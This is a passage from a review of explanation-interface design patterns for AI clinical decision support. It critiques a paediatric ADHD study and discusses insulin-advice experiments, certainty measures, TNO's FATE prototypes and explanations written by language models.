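### Problems with the authors' claims

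Schoonderwoerd and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the study measured opinions of printed pages. The paediatricians could not adjust the similarity ranges, choose an alternative diagnosis or change one of Miriam's scores, so they never tried the interactive features that distinguish several of the patterns. The paediatrician who did not understand the counterfactual screen might have understood it after changing a score and seeing the result. The statement about trust drew more neutral answers than any other, and Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find trust hard to judge.

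All six paediatricians rated the confusion matrix as important or very important, including the one who did not understand it. This complicates the paper's argument that people have to understand a screen before they can judge its importance. That paediatrician was probably rating how important it is to know the system's performance, and others may have done the same with other screens.

Neerincx and colleagues also compared each paediatrician's importance ratings with those from the first study. They found a mean difference of 0.85 points, which they call "relatively strong consistency" and take as a sign that the screens communicate what they should. But 0.85 is a large difference when most ratings are high. If someone picked 3, 4 or 5 at random both times, the two ratings would differ by 0.89 points on average. The real ratings included some lower ones, so random answers would have differed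 somewhat more, but a difference of 0.85 is still weak evidence of consistency.

Neerincx and colleagues conclude that all the clinicians found the explanations important and understandable, and that the explanations support trust calibration and decision-making. Their results contradict the claim about understanding, because two of the six clinicians each failed to understand a screen. Most of the paediatricians were also neutral about whether the description of ADHD improved their decisions, and one strongly disagreed that it did.

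The paper also contains two smaller errors. The only screen that everyone agreed would improve their decisions is the comparison with other cases in the results section, but the comparison with a typical case in the discussion. The discussion also calls the comparison with other cases a "partial dependency plot", which could mislead a designer who looks up the term. Such a plot shows how a model's output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, whereas this screen shows real patients.

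### Later patterns and interfaces

A later review, *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces* (Jung, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), condenses 240 recommendations from 47 articles into 64. It includes DoReMi among the frameworks for organising the design process. More than half of the 64 recommendations come from only one or two articles. The reviewers conclude that nobody can yet give specific, directly usable design rules for AI-based CDSSs, and that proof that the recommendations work is still lacking. The twelve patterns are more concrete than most of this advice, but they also lack proof that they work.

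Sheng and colleagues consider the 2021 paper too narrow because it covers only explanations. From 43 papers they derived 12 patterns, which also draw on published research and on facts about the training data. One pattern hides the AI's prediction until clinicians have entered their own judgement, and another hides explanations until clinicians ask for them. They also describe when not to use a pattern. For example, delaying a prediction could be dangerous with suspected sepsis, and changing one input while holding related ones constant can give misleading results, which is a problem for counterfactual screens like pattern 8. *Formalizing explanation design through interaction patterns in human-AI decision support* (Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues, 2025) proposes patterns for the order in which a system reveals its explanations.

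Sheng and colleagues also had 14 interface designers use their patterns to sketch systems, and all 14 valued having concrete solutions. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested their patterns only on clinicians, although designers would be using them.

Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, tested mock-ups of a system that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. They first let future users narrow 17 types of explanation down to five, a step the paediatric team skipped. Four doctors and four nurses then discussed the designs in separate groups. Both groups liked a short display next to the recommendation, which showed the system's certainty as a traffic light, a percentage and a label. The doctors also liked a second screen with more detail, but the nurses doubted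 they would use it.

The doctors' reaction to if-then rules is especially relevant to pattern 7. Three of the four agreed that the rules were easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer. Yet all four rated them unsuitable for clinical work and wanted them removed. They feared that simplified rules would give users a false sense of understanding the model, and that inexperienced colleagues might learn unvalidated medical rules from the screen. The rules approximated the model in much the same way as pattern 7, although they did not compare the recommendation with an alternative. The paediatricians were never asked whether a screen was suitable for clinical work, so a similar objection could easily have gone unnoticed.

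## What experiments and later systems show

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues recognised that ratings cannot replace measurements of how people behave. Neerincx had already co-authored two experiments that measured behaviour, with discouraging results. The experiments appeared online in October 2020, about eight months before the paediatric study.

### Two experiments on insulin advice

In the experiments reported in *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and needing to choose an insulin dose before a meal. Each situation described three factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature, and a fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose than usual.

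One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a contrastive rule, for example that the system advised a higher dose because the temperature was above 26 °C and would otherwise have advised a lower one. A third group saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had. The rules closely resemble pattern 7 (why this diagnosis and not another), and the examples are related to pattern 10 (comparison to other cases) but simpler.

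The first experiment measured understanding in 45 people. In a learning block of 18 trials, they read a situation, the system's advice and any explanation, then chose a dose, with no feedback on whether it was correct. In a testing block of 30 new situations, they predicted what the system would advise and picked the factor that determined its advice. They also rated how well they understood the system.

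The second experiment measured persuasion and decisions in 45 other people. This time the system used wrong thresholds for three factors. For example, people needed a higher dose above 26 °C, but the system applied its heat rule only above 31 °C. The system gave wrong advice in six of the 18 learning trials, and participants learned after each trial whether their choice was correct. They then made 30 more decisions while seeing the advice and explanations. The researchers counted how often participants followed the advice, right or wrong, and how often they chose the correct dose.

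In the results below, F compares differences between groups with differences within them. Partial η² measures how much of the variation the type of explanation accounts for. The researchers treated p-values below .05 as significant.

| Measure | Overall test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the decisive factor | F(2, 42) = 14.816, p < .001, partial η² = .414 | Better with rules than with examples or no explanation |
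| Predicting the advice | p = .264 | No significant difference |
| Self-rated understanding | F(2, 41) = 7.222, p = .002, partial η² = .261 | Higher with rules than with no explanation |
| Following the advice | F(2, 41) = 11.593, p < .001, partial η² = .361 | More often with either type of explanation |
| Correct decisions | F(2, 41) = 1.716, p = .192, partial η² = .077 | No significant difference |
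| Self-rated ability to tell when the advice was correct | F(2, 41) = 2.848, p = .069, partial η² = .122 | No significant difference |

Rule-based explanations helped people find the factor behind the advice, although people without explanations already found it almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. People who saw rules felt that they understood the system better, but they were not significantly better at predicting what it would do next. Across all participants, self-rated understanding had practically no correlation with correct predictions (r = −.007) and no significant correlation with finding the decisive factor (r = .192, p = .211).

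In the second paediatric study, the paediatricians rated whether each screen helped them understand how the system works. Those ratings may not show how well they understood it, because Van der Waa's participants answered similar questions and their answers did not correspond to what they had learned.

People followed the advice more often with rules (p = .049) and with examples (p < .001) than without explanations. The result for rules is much weaker than the result for examples, and it is fragile. The researchers excluded one person who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and they report that this changed the outcome.

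Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice "even when incorrect". Their persuasion measure doesn't separate correct advice from incorrect advice, but the number of correct decisions supports their conclusion. Participants had only two options, so each additional time they followed the advice, they gained a correct decision if it was right and lost one if it was wrong. If explanations had only made people follow more of the correct advice, correct decisions would have risen as much as agreement did, but they rose only slightly, and not significantly. Because the system was right two thirds of the time, a small rise is roughly what to expect if explanations made people agree more often whether or not the advice was correct.

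### The conflict with the 2021 conclusion

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues conclude that explanations support a critical attitude, "reducing the risk of over-reliance". They did not measure reliance, and the insulin experiments suggest the opposite. Their reference list omits those experiments, although Neerincx co-authored both papers. For pattern 7, they cite the 2018 paper that introduced the method but not the later test of contrastive rules on people.

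The insulin experiments do not rule out that explanations could improve doctors' decisions. Their participants were lay people, while the paediatricians were experienced doctors who could reject advice that made no medical sense. The advice was also much simpler than a diagnosis, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. With only 45 people each, the experiments could easily have missed a modest improvement in decisions.

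The explanations left out most of what the paediatricians asked for. They contained no evidence against the advice, no statement of certainty and no figures on how often the system was right. Such figures might have helped. In the first experiment the system was always right, but people estimated its accuracy at 75% on average. In the second it was right 67% of the time, and people again estimated 75%, even though they had seen it make mistakes. Pattern 12 (performance on similar cases) would have given them the correct figure.

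These replies show only that the twelve patterns might work better than the explanations in the experiments. The lay participants also found out immediately whether each decision was correct, an advantage that paediatricians usually lack.

Several participants said the explanations lacked a causal rationale, meaning a reason why a factor such as heat should change the dose. The twelve patterns also lack one.

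Van der Waa and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which rules helped people understand a system mainly when they explained why it did something, and less when they explained why it did not do something else. This finding raises doubt about pattern 7, where a screen explains why the diagnosis is not autism.

### Experiments with clinicians

Physicians who graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, did better when they saw an AI's prediction, mainly because they switched to its answer when they disagreed with it. Adding explanations made no significant difference, so expertise alone doesn't make an explanation useful. The explanations lacked explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could have helped the physicians spot a wrong prediction. The twelve patterns also leave out such reasons.

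Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied how ten sonographers used a model that estimates gestational age from ultrasound images. The model explained its estimates with prototypes, which are representative examples, so the study bears most directly on pattern 11 (comparison to typical cases). The researchers measured trust, reliance and performance, and emphasise how much all three varied between clinicians. This fits the spread in the paediatricians' ratings, and shows variation in behaviour as well as preferences. If the same explanation affects clinicians differently, performance can improve on average while some clinicians do worse.

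In a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, as summarised by van der Waa and colleagues, explanations with too many factors led to over-reliance, while those with too few led people to rely on their own judgement. This matters for pattern 4 (supporting and contradicting information), because a designer has to decide how many bars the chart should contain and the pattern has no rule for this.

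### Certainty from similar patients

Schoonderwoerd and Neerincx also worked on a way to calculate certainty that users might understand. In van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, the basic idea is to look at what happened in similar past cases. In its simplest form, the measure works like this for Miriam:

1. Find the k past patients most similar to her.
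2. Count those for whom the system's current suggestion, ADHD, would have been correct.
3. Subtract those who turned out to have a different diagnosis or none.
4. Divide the result by k.

certainty = (similar cases with ADHD − similar cases without ADHD) / k

The certainty lies between −1 and 1. If 15 of the 20 most similar children had ADHD, it is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5. A refined version gives more weight to closer matches. Computing the certainty requires no access to the model's internal workings, and the system can justify it by listing the children it counted.

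The certainty value is easy to misread, because 0.5 means that 75% of the similar children had ADHD. It also has a problem that the designers of pattern 3 wanted to avoid. If 9 of the 20 children had ADHD, 6 had no abnormality, 3 had autism and 2 had an anxiety disorder, the certainty would be (9 − 11) / 20 = −0.1, although ADHD would still be the most likely diagnosis.

Van der Waa and colleagues report that such measures can be as accurate as other confidence measures and behave more predictably. They also ran two user experiments, a qualitative study with operators who supervise a ship's autopilot and an online study about self-driving cars. They conclude that reasoning from past cases helps users understand how the system arrives at its certainty. None of this work involved clinicians, and the insulin experiments are a reason not to assume that better understanding leads to better decisions.

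The 2020 paper also suggests showing the similar cases in a parallel-coordinates plot, the chart used in pattern 10. So the idea was less new in 2021 than Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggested, and two of them had helped propose it.

### FATE and the promised trial

At the end of their paper, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues wrote that they were building the patterns into a working prototype and would test it over several sessions to see how learning, trust and performance changed. They also wanted to try the patterns on other problems, including diabetes in adults.

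The most likely successor is FATE, a TNO project on fair and explainable decision support. In 2021 its researchers described a prototype for type 2 diabetes that showed certainty, evidence for and against the output, contrastive and example-based explanations, and the system's performance. These components match patterns 3, 4, 7, 10 and 12, and the two projects share authors, so the prototype probably grew out of the patterns.

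TNO's *AI in training* (2024) describes FATE's diabetes work through the example of Ayla, a Turkish-Dutch woman of almost 60 at high risk of the disease, but reports no trial results. In it, Schoonderwoerd says that explaining advice step by step and being honest about uncertainty will lead to greater trust. Greater trust is a weaker goal than the calibrated trust of the 2021 paper.

The article also describes a problem relevant to pattern 8 (counterfactuals about the diagnosis). FATE's model learned that women were more susceptible to type 2 diabetes than men, so the researchers had to prevent the system from advising a woman to become a man. Showing how a prediction depends on sex can be informative, but a patient can't act on it. A designer who reuses pattern 8 for treatment advice therefore has to mark which features a person can change.

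### Decision support in Dutch youth healthcare

TNO (2026) describes a newer system, closer to Miriam's case, that it developed with youth healthcare organisations and suppliers of digital records. Professionals in this field work with more than 30 guidelines that change continuously. The system uses data from a child's record to work out which recommendations apply. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to process and write ordinary language, help make the unstructured parts of the record usable.

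TNO tested the decision support on practical cases with healthcare professionals. TNO reports that AI is very well suited to flagging possible abnormalities, such as heart, hip and skin conditions. The system's advice on follow-up actions matched the professionals' advice less often, mainly because information was missing and practice varies between professionals and regions. TNO gives no figures, and matching the professionals' advice does not show that the system was correct.

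TNO's account does not mention the twelve patterns or show that the developers used them. Still, the patterns are relevant to the two causes of disagreement. Pattern 9 would help with missing information, since it shows users what else would make the system more certain. Regional differences are harder to handle, because if two regions reasonably follow up the same finding in different ways, there is no single correct answer for the confusion matrix in pattern 12.

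### What changes with language models

The patterns suit a classifier (a model that chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses) whose inputs have names and values. Miriam's questionnaire scores are ideal inputs. The patterns are less suited to a paediatrician's written notes, though some work better with them than others.

| Patterns | What the screen needs | What changes with free text |
|---|---|---|
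| 1 | A named diagnosis | Very little |
| 3 and 6 | Comparable scores for a list of diagnoses | Designers have to define the list and check the scores |
| 12 | Past cases with correct answers | Designers have to decide what counts as correct |
| 2, 4 and 5 | Named features | The screen has to point to passages instead |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Features with values that can vary or be missing | Designers have to decide which changes to the text make sense |
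| 10 and 11 | Features that allow comparison between patients | Similarity between whole texts has no readable axes |

FATE's researchers ran into some of these problems when they applied the system to Dutch court cases. In *The FATE System Iterated*, De Boer, Vethman and colleagues used a model that turns each document into a list of numbers and compares the lists to find similar cases. The model is much simpler than a modern language model, but it too takes free text as input. Their counterfactual explanations identify the words whose removal would move a case to a different topic. In one example, a case would fall under manslaughter instead of murder without the words "sawed-off gunshot" and "shot".

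This explanation is useful mainly because it could show a lawyer that the system was relying on the wrong words. Dutch law distinguishes murder from manslaughter by premeditation, not by the weapon.

Deleting words also differs from changing a value. If a paediatrician lowers Miriam's attention-problem score, the result describes a more attentive child, but if the software deletes "easily distracted" from her notes, the result contains no information about her attention.

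The court documents ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands of words, and de Boer and colleagues also found that existing methods could not search them word by word in a practical amount of time. They instead used larger segments that experts consider meaningful, such as legal arguments. A medical version could use symptoms or test results, which would again provide something like named features.

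A language model can also create the features by reading the notes and filling in a structured list, which a classifier or a set of guidelines then uses. Most of the patterns would still work in such a system, but Pattern 5, which shows how a feature was identified, would become much more important. The paediatricians gave this element one of the lower ratings, but Miriam's scores came from completed questionnaires. If a model had inferred "impulsive" from a sentence in her file, the paediatricians would have had good reason to want to see that sentence.

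The model could instead write the whole explanation. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* and call it "Explanatory AI". They argue that feature scores show how an algorithm decided, while practitioners need to know why a recommendation makes sense. A language model can draw on medical knowledge, adapt its wording to the listener and answer follow-up questions. It could explain to Miriam's mother why trouble concentrating in two settings suggests ADHD, which none of the twelve patterns does.

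Meske and colleagues base their proposal on theory, observations and interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts. They illustrate their principles with five mock-up screens, so the work is at a similar stage to the twelve patterns in 2021. They also acknowledge the question of how to keep such explanations faithful to the system and medically valid.

That question is more serious for a language model's explanation than for a bar chart, because the model can write a medically sound argument for ADHD that has nothing to do with why the system suggested it. It may be able to write an equally convincing argument when the suggestion is wrong. Even in the insulin experiments, where the rules and examples did describe how the system behaved, people followed its advice more often without making significantly better decisions. Developers could test for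 this risk by giving clinicians fluent explanations of deliberately wrong diagnoses and counting how many they reject.
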